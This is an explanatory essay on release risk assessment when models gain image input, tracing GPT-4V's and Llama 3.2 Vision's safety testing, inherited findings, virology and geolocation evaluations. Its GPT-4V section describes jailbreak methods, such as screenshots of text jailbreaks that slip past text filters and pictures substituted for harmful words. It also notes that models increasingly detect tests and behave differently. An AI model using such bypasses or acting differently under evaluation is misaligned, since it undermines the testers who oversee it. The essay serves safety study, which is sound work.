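# Risk assessment when an AI model gains a new modality or capability

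## What a release risk assessment does, and why a new capability needs its own

A release risk assessment is an AI developer's work to find out what harm a model could cause, reduce that harm, and decide whether it can accept what is left before it gives other people access to the model. The assessment covers the model in one form, but the developer usually goes on changing it. A chatbot that took only typed text when it was tested may later accept photographs, hold a spoken conversation, produce video or operate a computer. A company that ran the model on its own servers may publish it for anyone to download. After such a change, only some of the findings from earlier tests will still be true. Repeating every test takes time, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.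 Developers therefore have to choose which findings to keep and which to test again.

### Modality, capability and form of release

A modality is a kind of input or output that a model handles, such as text, images, audio or video. A chatbot gains a modality when it starts accepting images, so that a user can show it a photo of the inside of a fridge and ask what to cook. A capability is something the model can do with the inputs and outputs it has. A text-only chatbot gains a capability when it progresses from explaining how tax returns work to completing one correctly. The form of release is who can use the model, and how. This changes if the developer lets people download the chatbot and run it on their own laptops, even though the model itself stays the same.

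The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven forms of release, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one whose weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), training data and code are all free to download. In between, a developer can offer the model only inside an app, let other companies' software send it requests, let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), or publish its weights. Publishing the weights is the largest step because the developer cannot recall the copies, can see little of what people do with them, and cannot stop anyone from retraining the model so that it no longer refuses requests.

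These changes tend to arrive together. When an assistant starts accepting photographs, a new modality, it can also read medicine labels, a new capability. A combination can also be riskier than its parts. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety report on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, singles out prompts in which the words and the picture are each harmless but together make a harmful request. For instance, someone who sends a picture of a neighbour's front door and asks "How do I open this?" may be asking for help breaking in.

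### What developers do for any release

Much of a model's protection comes from measures that developers apply regardless of what the model can do. The first is to remove training data that would teach the model dangerous skills. For example, an image generator trained on pictures of naked people is easier to misuse to make fake intimate images of real people. Filtering makes mistakes and is expensive on very large datasets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges it more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

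Developers then train the model to decline harmful requests. Human raters score its answers, and developers train it towards the answers that score well. Developers also collect jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its safety rules, and train the model to resist them. Red teams then try to make the system fail or cause harm, to find what the training missed. Once the model is in use, separate filters check what users send and what the model sends back, and monitoring systems look for accounts with a pattern of misuse.

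None of these measures is reliable alone. Monitoring has trouble catching a user who splits a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and asks for each in a separate conversation. Red-teaming results depend on the team, its instructions and the number of rounds, so finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. Developers therefore layer the measures, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Some attacks still get through. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update of November 2025, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

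A new capability adds a further problem because developers built each layer for the channels and uses they knew about. A filter that scans typed words cannot read a photograph of a handwritten note, and raters who scored only text have given the model no guidance on how to respond to a picture of a stranger's face. In the model card for *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, a downloadable model that accepts images, Meta wrote that new capabilities require "specific considerations" in addition to the practices that apply to every generative model.

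### The steps of an assessment

Assessing a single release involves, roughly in order, a threat model, tests, safeguards, a judgement of the remaining risk, and publication. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It describes the steps in enough detail to follow one case through.

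A threat model describes who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. One of OpenAI's threat models involves a novice with only a basic technical background who uses an AI model to create a known biological threat. OpenAI divides the novice's path into five stages: having the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. Testers can then measure something specific, such as whether the model can help a person work out why a laboratory procedure has failed.

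Testers try to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, which may be much more than an ordinary user sees. They run it at its strongest settings, with the best supporting software they have, and use a version that almost never refuses. If the company intends to publish the weights, they also fine-tune the model, since an attacker could do the same. They start with automated tests and decide in advance which scores would signal a possible problem. Expert red teaming or laboratory studies can follow. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A newer difficulty, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

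If the tests show a dangerous capability, the developer lists the plausible ways it could lead to harm in this deployment and matches each to a safeguard. OpenAI also asks for a way to measure each safeguard and a standard it must meet. The developer may argue that users cannot draw the capability out of the model, that monitors will stop them before they do much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on, but has since called that approach flawed. That criticism seems right, because a refusal shows only that the model declines that question in that wording.

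Then someone has to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient. Leadership makes the decision, with or without the group's advice. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons, though it may redact or summarise them.

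Release risk assessments have an obvious weakness because the developer writes the threat model, runs most of the tests and accepts the remaining risk on everyone else's behalf. OpenAI provides for outside testers only when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

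### Uplift, marginal risk, and the High and Critical levels

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with the model than with other available tools. If 5 in 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory protocol with textbooks and a search engine, and 25 in 100 complete it with the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The figure depends on which tools the comparison group may use. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays the same as newer models come out.

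Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. That baseline changes as other models and tools come out, so marginal risk depends on the market as well as the model. If 23 of those 100 novices can already complete the protocol with a rival's public model, the new release adds only 2 points, although its uplift over the tools of 2021 is still 20.

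*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) developed marginal risk into a method for judging models with downloadable weights. Its six steps appear in the proceedings of a convening at Columbia, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The assessor specifies the threat model, examines the risk that exists without open models, reviews existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The method helps assessors avoid blaming a new model for risks that search engines already create, but small increases in risk can still add up to a large one over successive releases.

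OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, to decide how much protection a model needs. A model is High if its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical if they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI applied these levels to three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
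| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new attack strategies against hardened targets from a broad goal alone |
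| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months on end |

OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a High model and, where the threat is misuse, sufficient safeguards before outside release. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Neither level refers to a modality, so camera input or a voice matters under this framework only if it helps a model reach one of these levels. Many of the harms that come with cameras and voices are far smaller than those the framework covers.

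### Model cards and system cards

The documents in which developers publish their findings grew out of a much shorter one, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. The proposal was meant for models with a single job, and its two examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. Part of the motive was a failure that users had discovered. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. A model card would give test results separately for different groups of people. It would also list the model's intended uses, the uses outside its scope, and its differences from earlier versions.

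System cards cover the product around a model as well as the model itself. Meta published the idea in February 2022, and OpenAI has credited both it and the model card as inspirations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* covers the dangers posed by the model's limitations and abilities, then the changes OpenAI made to the model and the product. Both kinds of card are now common practice. But a card describes one version, and a limit such as "for use on text only" no longer holds once the developer adds image input. The developer must then either write about the new use or refer readers back to the old card.

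### Three questions about a new capability

A developer that adds a capability to a model needs to determine which findings from the existing risk assessment still hold, which need retesting because the new capability changes them, and which harms are new.

An inherited assessment is an earlier finding that a developer applies to a new model without repeating the test. The phrase comes from the GPT-4V system card, where OpenAI wrote that the model "inherits the assessment" of GPT-4 in several areas, including weapons. Developers that do test again often use a converted test, which is an existing text test presented in another modality, such as by reading it aloud or showing it as a screenshot.

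A developer might add image input to a text assistant so that users can photograph something and ask about it. In this example, the developer has already established that the assistant declines 99 in 100 requests for help with violence, programs too poorly to be much use to an attacker, and gives a novice no real help towards making a chemical weapon.

The finding about programming probably still holds, since adding vision does not help with writing malicious code. The case is stronger if the engineers left the underlying language model unchanged. Meta (2024) did this with Llama 3.2, training an adapter to connect an image encoder to the existing model without changing the language model's parameters. The findings about text then still apply, but they don't establish what the assistant will do when a prompt includes a picture.

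Chemistry is harder to classify. Image input gives the model no new chemical facts, so the developer can keep the finding about factual knowledge. But a novice who could not describe in words what had gone wrong in a flask can now photograph it. If the threat model includes help with failed procedures, the developer needs to test that part again with photographs.

The developer needs to test the assistant's refusals again. It can take the same 100 violent requests and photograph them written on paper, or replace single words with pictures, as OpenAI did when it substituted an image of a knife for the word "kill". Reusing the requests makes the results easy to compare. If the assistant declines 99 of them when typed and 80 when photographed, its refusal rate is 19 points lower for photographs. The developer should also test harmless pictures, since an assistant that refuses to discuss any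 photograph containing a kitchen knife has become less useful without becoming much safer. However, a test converted from text can only find harms that the text test already covered.

A man could photograph a woman on a train and ask the assistant who she is, a danger that no rewording of the old requests would uncover. The developer has to start again with a threat model in which a stalker uses a photo of a stranger's face to get her name and perhaps her address. It can test how often the assistant identifies people correctly without safeguards, train it to decline, and watch for accounts that upload many pictures of the same person. To judge the marginal risk, it would have to compare the assistant with the face-search tools that the stalker could already use. Other new harms can occur without anyone intending them, such as when a user with poor eyesight relies on the assistant to read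 a prescription and gets the wrong dose.

The answers would change again if the developer released the model in a different form. If the developer published the camera assistant's weights, it would need to reassess the finding about programming, because a buyer of hacking tools could fine-tune the model on code. The refusal rate would also apply only to unmodified copies. Company frameworks and laws differ on which changes require a new assessment.

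Sorting findings in this way takes judgement, and wrongly inheriting a finding is harder to notice than repeating a test unnecessarily. An unnecessary test takes some time but shows that nothing has changed. A developer that wrongly inherits a finding runs no test that could correct it, and may first hear of the error from its users. The reliability of an inherited finding therefore depends on the stated reason for believing that the new capability doesn't affect it.

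## Image input: GPT-4V

On 25 September 2023, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures as well as text. OpenAI had already finished training the model in 2022, on text and images together, and outside testers had been sending it photographs since March 2023. In September OpenAI opened image input to users in general, so it had to decide how much of its safety work on text still applied. It wrote new tests for harms that depend on a picture, and converted some of its text tests into images to see whether the model still refused. It kept its findings about weapons without repeating the tests, a decision that looks weaker now than it did in 2023.

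### People, puzzles and medical scans

OpenAI counted refusals to measure how GPT-4V behaved, and counted correct answers to questions with five options to measure what it was able to do. It used both measures to test whether the model identified people in photos. It took photos of celebrities and members of Congress from public datasets, and used pictures of its own employees to stand in for private individuals. After safety training, the model declined to identify people more than 98% of the time, and OpenAI reported that it had steered the model's accuracy to 0%. The accuracy must have been higher before that steering, so the protection for a stranger in a photo depends on the model's training to decline. This is weaker protection than inability, because somebody may find a wording that gets around it. OpenAI described the model's refusals about people as imperfect.

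OpenAI also tested for what it called ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions about a person that neither the picture nor the question supports. A user might upload a photo of two men and ask which is more dangerous, or a photo of a woman and ask what job she has. Early versions of GPT-4V answered such questions, frequently with stereotypes. When testers asked for advice for a woman in a photo, the model talked about body weight and body positivity. OpenAI took what it called a conservative approach and trained the model to decline, using examples that its red teamers had collected. It then measured a refusal rate of 100%. A model can reach 100% by declining nearly every question about a person, and OpenAI did not publish how often GPT-4V declined harmless ones.

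CAPTCHAs are the distorted letters and picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. OpenAI tested GPT-4V on public collections of them. The company saw a good score as a sign of visual reasoning but also as a danger, because a general-purpose solver that anyone can use would let programs into sites meant for people.

For medical images, OpenAI relied on red teamers with medical training, who tested the model as both a patient and a doctor might use it. The model sometimes answered a question correctly and then got it wrong when asked again. It could also confuse left and right. Doctors read a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image is the patient's left, and a mistake about this could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side of the body. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4V was not fit for any medical function. But a sample of requests from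 its roughly one thousand early testers in July and August 2023 included diagnoses, treatments and questions about taking medicines, and a warning in the system card was unlikely to stop such requests.

### Text tests in picture form

OpenAI found that GPT-4V refused typed requests as reliably as the text-only model did. It also built two tests, converted from text, to see whether a request that failed as text would succeed as an image.

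In one test, OpenAI made screenshots of a large set of known text jailbreaks. A text filter cannot read the words in a screenshot because the image is made of pixels, and the typed part of the message may only ask the model to do what the picture says. The message then passes the filter, but the model reads the words in the picture and may act on them. OpenAI responded by running incoming images through optical character recognition, which converts pictures of writing into text, and sending the result to its existing filter. Together with extra training, this brought the refusal rate on screenshots of forbidden requests to OpenAI's internal target of 100%. This solution depends on OpenAI running the model. With a downloadable model such as Llama 3.2 Vision, whoever runs the copy decides whether to filter anything.

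The other converted test used what OpenAI called image synonyms, such as a picture of a knife in place of "kill". OpenAI took the questions about violence, self-harm and similar subjects that it had written for GPT-4 and replaced up to two words in each with pictures. Character recognition can't catch these requests, because a picture of a knife contains no text to extract and the remaining typed words are harmless on their own. The request becomes harmful only when the model combines the words and pictures, so OpenAI had to teach the model to recognise such requests. It asked GPT-4 to choose the two most harmful phrases in each existing training example, replaced them with pictures from the web, and had people discard the examples that no longer made sense.

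After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. That figure probably overstates how reliably the model refuses, since OpenAI had made the training examples in much the same way as the test. Red teamers also found that pictures can convey meaning in ways that swapping words for images would not reproduce. GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it could write a song or poem praising a lesser-known group when the user showed only the group's symbol. Converting a list of typed requests would not have revealed this failure, because typed requests contain names and the failure depends on leaving the name out. GPT-4V also recognized the medieval meaning of the Templar cross but missed its use by hate groups in the United States today.

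### What blind users wanted

Some of the most useful information came from ordinary use rather than adversarial testing. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind and low-vision people, used GPT-4V in an assistant that describes photos from a user's phone. Nearly 200 people tested it from March to early August 2023, and by September the group had grown to 16,000, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers reported that the assistant made basic errors with great confidence, such as telling one of them about a dish that was not on the menu. OpenAI reduced these errors during the pilot but did not eliminate them, and Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the assistant for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. Users could also switch from the assistant to a human volunteer.

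The testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of how people looked, including people they met, people in social media posts, and themselves. OpenAI was training the model to withhold these descriptions. Sighted people get this information by looking around a room or in a mirror, so a refusal leaves blind users with less than everyone else already has. One tester wrote about what it meant to have descriptions of relatives who had died. The people in the photos have interests too, and most have not agreed to be described or identified. A system that can identify the person who has just sat down opposite a blind man can also identify a woman on a bus for a stalker. OpenAI was also concerned about biased descriptions and about laws on facial data.

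OpenAI compromised by designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces and people without naming them. This largely meets the request about family photographs, where the user knows who is in the picture. It doesn't help someone who wants to know which colleague has come in, and OpenAI said it hoped to find a way to allow that one day. The pilot also exposed a limit of the refusal tests. The person identification test counts every refusal as a success, regardless of who is asking or why.

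### The weapons findings that GPT-4V inherited

For the gravest risks, OpenAI relied on its earlier assessments of GPT-4 when it evaluated GPT-4V. Those assessments covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, weapons development, interaction with other systems, and emergent dangers such as self-replication. OpenAI's stated reason, in the card's second footnote, was that image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories".

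This approach has some merit. Image input adds nothing to what GPT-4 knew about pathogens, so a developer with limited time can reasonably focus on faces and medical scans, where it makes an obvious difference.

The remaining case is the novice who photographs a failed experiment to find out what went wrong. A model's ability to help depends partly on how well it reads pictures, and in 2023 GPT-4V read scientific pictures badly. Red teamers found that it ran neighbouring labels together into terms that do not exist, overlooked mathematical symbols, and misidentified drugs from drawings of their chemical structure. These errors supported OpenAI's conclusion, but would stop supporting it once the model learned to read such pictures. The footnote does not distinguish this temporary reason from the broader claim that images don't matter to this risk, which might stay true for many years.

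Other passages of the card also fit poorly with the footnote. In the conclusion, OpenAI said it had studied "capability jumps" in high-risk domains and gave scientific proficiency as an example. It also warned that solving CAPTCHAs would let AI systems interact with systems intended for humans, although the footnote lists system interaction as an area that images leave unchanged. For system interaction, at least, the inheritance was already doubtful when OpenAI published the card.

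For biology, the best later evidence comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can help when practical work in a virology laboratory goes wrong. SecureBio, a group that works on preventing pandemics, built the test and described the first results in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists wrote the questions from their own experience, other virologists reviewed them without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image. SecureBio left out the most hazardous material.

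To establish a human baseline, SecureBio gave each expert only questions from their own specialities. The experts averaged 22.1%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, five months after the GPT-4V card, was the first model to beat the median expert. No one knew this at the time, because the test did not yet exist. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, and the model outscored every expert who had taken the test. Its successor did too, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

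| Who took the VCT | Score | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, on their own specialities | 22.1% (average) | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release, April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | about 54% | 100% |

These scores are easy to overinterpret. The answer key records a consensus among several virologists, and individual experts often disagree with it, which partly explains their low average. SecureBio says the VCT does not measure hazard as such, since the methods it covers are used daily in harmless research. Answering a test question well is also not the same as running a successful experiment. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT among the three most common benchmarks in the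 field, and it is fair to ask whether any of the three measures the actual risk.

The scores also do not show that image input caused the improvement. SecureBio has modelled two text-only tests on the VCT, one on general molecular biology and one on dangerous human pathogens, and GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on those as well, with 56.2% and 64.7%. Much of the rise must come from better knowledge and reasoning, which would have improved without image input. To isolate the effect of the image, a tester would have to give the model the same laboratory problem twice, once with a novice's photograph and once with the same novice's written description. The VCT scores do not include that comparison, so OpenAI may have been correct in its narrow claim that adding image input to the GPT-4 of 2023 changed little.

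The VCT shows that the inherited finding was soon out of date. A developer who applied it to a model released in 2024 would have been relying on a test of a weaker system and on an assumption about images that nobody had checked against laboratory photographs. That would have been a mistake whether the new danger came from better image perception or better reasoning.

Developers changed their practice accordingly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included a test of "multimodal virology" in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out afterwards that the model would give the kind of help with weapons that requires stronger protection under its own rules (a level it calls ASL-3), and it released the model with that protection. Anthropic listed multimodal virology again in its 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6.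 In *Frontier Red Team*, Anthropic wrote that Claude had gone within a year from scoring below experts on the VCT to scoring comfortably above them, so findings of this kind about biology need to be dated.

Developers still reuse earlier assessments, and some justify doing so better than footnote 2 does. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a model for biology and drug research that OpenAI trained further from GPT-5.5. The card omits test results from other fields on the grounds that the model's abilities there are comparable to GPT-5.5's and its safety training is the same. OpenAI thus keeps old findings only outside the area it changed, and gives a reason that someone could check by measurement. Developers can also carry over safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. If the smaller model turns out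 not to need them, some biologists will have had harmless questions refused. By contrast, wrongly carrying over a finding of low risk leaves a model without protection it needs.

### From a city to a street

OpenAI also wrote that, in most cases, GPT-4V could identify where a photo was taken only down to the city, and that this made it less likely that someone could find a person's precise location with the model alone. Unlike the claim in the footnote, this one was based on a new test. OpenAI cited a dataset of images from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a street view, and another for matching street-level pictures with aerial ones.

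People mostly post pictures that contain clues to where they were taken, such as a café's name or a street sign. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images and found that accuracy depended on the kind of picture. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 61% of images within one kilometre of their true location on a set made to resemble social media posts, most of which contained some writing. On street views sampled from around the world, it placed only 11.6% within 100 kilometres. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also tested models on street views in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, and many had a median error of less than 300 kilometres.

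GPT-4 Turbo, an early successor to GPT-4V, placed 60% of the social-media-like pictures within a kilometre, almost as many as GPT-4.1. This result is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's claim. Grainge and colleagues did not test GPT-4V, which may have been weaker. But the city-level limit was probably due largely to the pictures OpenAI used, and it may have been wrong for ordinary posts from the start.

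A model might do well on public pictures because it saw them in training. Two groups ruled this out by using new photos. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 pictures with iPhones in six parts of California, including selfies and photos of private homes. They counted a guess as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (about 564 metres), the radius that California's privacy law uses to define precise location data. The reasoning models they tested were this precise on 11.6% of the photos with one guess and 15.0% with three, and GPT-5 reached 22% with three. That was about twice the rate of people who could search the internet but had little or no practice at locating photos. Accuracy was lower for pictures taken in and around homes, which would be the most useful to a stalker.

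The other new photos came from Bellingcat, an investigative group that locates pictures as part of its work. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave each model 52 unpublished photos, many of them chosen to be difficult, and asked for one set of coordinates for each. Several models placed at least ten within a kilometre, and the best placed more than half within 25 kilometres. None came close to finding the exact spot every time. Anthropic had claimed in September 2026 that its models were approaching superhuman skill at this task, based on a comparison with GeoGuessr players. Postma and Ramalho point out that the game gives almost the same score to a guess 500 metres away as to one five kilometres away, a difference that matters to someone looking for a house.

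OpenAI's sentence is still literally true of difficult photos, since "most cases" do fall outside the right neighbourhood. But the reassurance OpenAI drew from it is unwarranted, because someone looking for a particular woman will usually have more than one photo from her account. If each photo has a one in five chance of giving away the neighbourhood, and the chances are independent, five photos give about a two in three chance that at least one will. He would still have to work out which guess was right, but he can compare the candidates with street views online.

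Results also depend on how testers ask. Grainge and colleagues recorded Google's downloadable model Gemma 3 27B as naming the right city only 2.3% of the time, but they noted that Gemma models consistently failed to give direct predictions, and failing to answer in the required form scores the same as not being able to identify the city. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Find Your Location Using A Photo Without GPS Data, Tags?* reports that McAfee, which sells security software, found that the same model named the right city and country for 87% of some 21,000 travel photos. Travel photos are easier, and McAfee has an interest in alarming its customers, but the gap is still too wide to take the lower figure as a measure of what the model can do.

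Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a 2026 report from a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists covert surveillance, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and threats against women among the likely harms. People could once protect themselves by deleting the location data stored in the image file, but that no longer helps when the background reveals the location.

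By 2023, OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people, state traits such as age and race, or make ungrounded inferences, but not requests to locate a photo. It relied on the model's inability to locate photos precisely, so no trained refusal was in place when that ability improved. Some later models have declined more of these requests. The Claude models answered so few questions in the California test that Luo and colleagues left them out of their comparison with non-experts. By October 2026, Claude models were among the most accurate in Postma and Ramalho's test, where the only tool that rejected photos as unsuitable for geolocation was a commercial geolocation service.

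### How system cards test image input now

Image input has since become routine, and descriptions of the tests have become shorter. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of three sentences and a table. OpenAI sends the model forbidden requests that combine text and images, using a set of tests it introduced for ChatGPT agent, and compares the results with the previous model's.

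For GPT-4V in 2023, OpenAI counted refusals and separately scored their style, giving credit only to short ones. It now measures safe completion, meaning that the response contains nothing its policies forbid. Suppose a user photographs the bottles under a sink and asks which two would make a poisonous gas. A model that declines to give a recipe but warns that some of the products are dangerous together has completed the request safely, although the warning would have lowered its style score in 2023. Astra generally did better on safe completion than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hateful content, one of the areas where red teamers had found GPT-4V unreliable, but the difference was not statistically significant.

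A fixed set of requests works well for detecting that a new model has become worse at a task earlier models could do. It cannot show what a model can work out from a laboratory photograph, so developers also need image questions in their tests of biological skill. Some developers leave those questions out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a text-only VCT result because 172 of the 279 questions in the version it used require images. It notes this next to the result and warns readers not to treat the score as performance on the complete test.

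## Image input in a downloadable model: Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision on 25 September 2024, exactly a year after OpenAI published the GPT-4V system card. The model accepts text and images and replies in text. It comes in sizes of about 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. Meta published the weights of both for download, so its safety findings had to hold when other people ran the model on their own computers.

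In the model card, Meta reported new work on some risks of image input. It carried over other findings from Llama 3.1, the text-only family it had released two months earlier, and referred readers to the Llama 3.1 card for older capabilities. Some of its reasons for carrying findings over are better than the one OpenAI gave for doing so with GPT-4V, mainly because of how Meta built the model. However, the card contains no safety scores, so outsiders can examine the reasoning but can't check the results.

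### An adapter on an unchanged language model

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the layer below. Meta started with a trained Llama 3.1 text model and a separate image encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers. It then added cross-attention layers, which let the language model use the encoder's output. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on an earlier development version, reports that Meta placed one of these layers after every fourth layer of the language model. Meta trained the new layers and the encoder on about six billion image-text pairs. It did not change the language model's own parameters, either at this stage or when it later trained the model to converse about images.

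Meta explained in its launch post, *Llama 3.2* (2024), that it had done this to keep the text abilities intact. If a user sends only text, the new layers have no image to process. In its developer documentation, also titled *Llama 3.2*, Meta describes the vision models as functionally the same as the Llama 3.1 models for text-only input. Repeating the text-only tests would therefore add little.

OpenAI could not make this argument about GPT-4V, which it had trained on text and images together. Other developers change part of the language model when they add vision. For *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024), researchers froze only layers 6 to 14 of Llama 2, which they call the safety layers, and trained the rest. A developer who released such a model would need to retest its refusals of text requests.

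Meta's argument does not cover prompts with pictures, because information from the picture enters the language model at many points and safety training on text may not have prepared it for the combination. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an earlier, simpler case in which safety training in English did not readily carry over to the other languages Meta tested, and Meta had to collect examples in each language. Refusals learned from text may transfer just as poorly to pictures. Meta added safety examples to the vision model's training, but published no refusal rate for requests that include pictures.

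In the launch post, Meta also called the vision models "drop-in replacements" for the text models. That is fair for text, but a company that swaps one into its customer service chatbot and lets customers upload images will need a new filter.

### What Meta tested again and what it carried over

The card covers the following risks. Meta gives no numerical result for any of them.

| Risk | New work for images | Carried over | Meta's reason for carrying it over |
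|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people in pictures | Evaluations and mitigations | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Chemical and biological weapons | "Additional targeted evaluations" | Uplift study on Llama 3.1 | Image input was unlikely to have increased scientific capabilities |
| Child safety | None described | Expert assessments and red teaming for Llama 3 | None given |
| Cyberattacks | None | Uplift and automation studies on Llama 3.1 | Vision is "not generally germane to cyber uplift" |
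| Other harmful requests | Adversarial tests and red teaming, with no separate account of images | Safety measures from Llama 3 | None given |
| Capabilities from earlier releases, such as tool use | None described | Guidance in the Llama 3.1 card | The same considerations apply |

To find the older results, a reader has to follow the references to the Llama 3.1 card and then to the Llama 3 paper. The card, which Meta published on pages such as *Llama 3.1 8B*, describes Meta's weapons and hacking studies, but the outcomes are in the paper. Meta wrote the Llama 3.1 card for a text-only model, so its section on new capabilities covers tools, languages and longer inputs. The Llama 3.2 card also refers developers to Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), whose July edition has chapters on tool calls, languages and coding, but none on images.

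When Llama 3.1 gained new languages and a longer context window, Meta said it had widened its safety tests to cover them, and it published results in the paper, including comparisons with competing models. It could have done the same for images when it released Llama 3.2 Vision two months later.

### Identifying people

Meta treated identifying people in images as a new risk and took "dedicated measures" against it, but did not report how often the models still named people. OpenAI had at least published a refusal rate for GPT-4V, which other testers can compare with their own.

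Meta's training data may have made Llama 3.2 less able to recognise people. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta blurred the faces in all its training images. If Meta used the same images for Llama 3.2, as the matching count of six billion image-text pairs suggests, the model had little chance to learn which face belongs to which name. Blurring is a stronger protection than training the model to refuse, but a developer could undo it by fine-tuning the model on labelled faces, and it doesn't stop the model from identifying someone by a name badge or a caption.

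The card does not discuss several risks that OpenAI had tested a year earlier: misreading medical scans, guessing a person's character from a photo, and working out where a photo was taken. Meta's use policy forbids practising medicine without a licence and inferring private information about people without the right to do so. These rules may deter a company with a legal department, but they are unlikely to deter a stalker.

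### Weapons and child safety

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's original weapons study, in which teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet. Others also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, consult hundreds of scientific papers and run code. Experts scored the plans on criteria such as scientific accuracy and the chance of success, and the scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Meta does not report the scores or the number of teams.

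The study tested text models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta built its larger vision model on the 70-billion version and its smaller one on an 8-billion version, so it was applying the finding to models that were no better with text than those tested. This is a good reason to accept the finding for planning on paper, which is what the study measured. The study did not test whether a model could help someone in a laboratory who sends it a photo of a failed experiment.

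Meta ran new tests, so it did more about this gap than OpenAI had for GPT-4V. It concluded that Llama 3.2 was unlikely to have gained scientific capabilities from image input. But Meta reports elsewhere in the same card that the larger model answered 60.3% of the questions in MMMU, a set of college-level problems with images that a text-only model cannot see. The larger model also scored 92.3% on a test of scientific diagrams, compared with 78.2% for GPT-4V in the Llama 3 paper. By this measure, Llama 3.2 had less of the weakness with scientific images that had supported OpenAI's conclusion.

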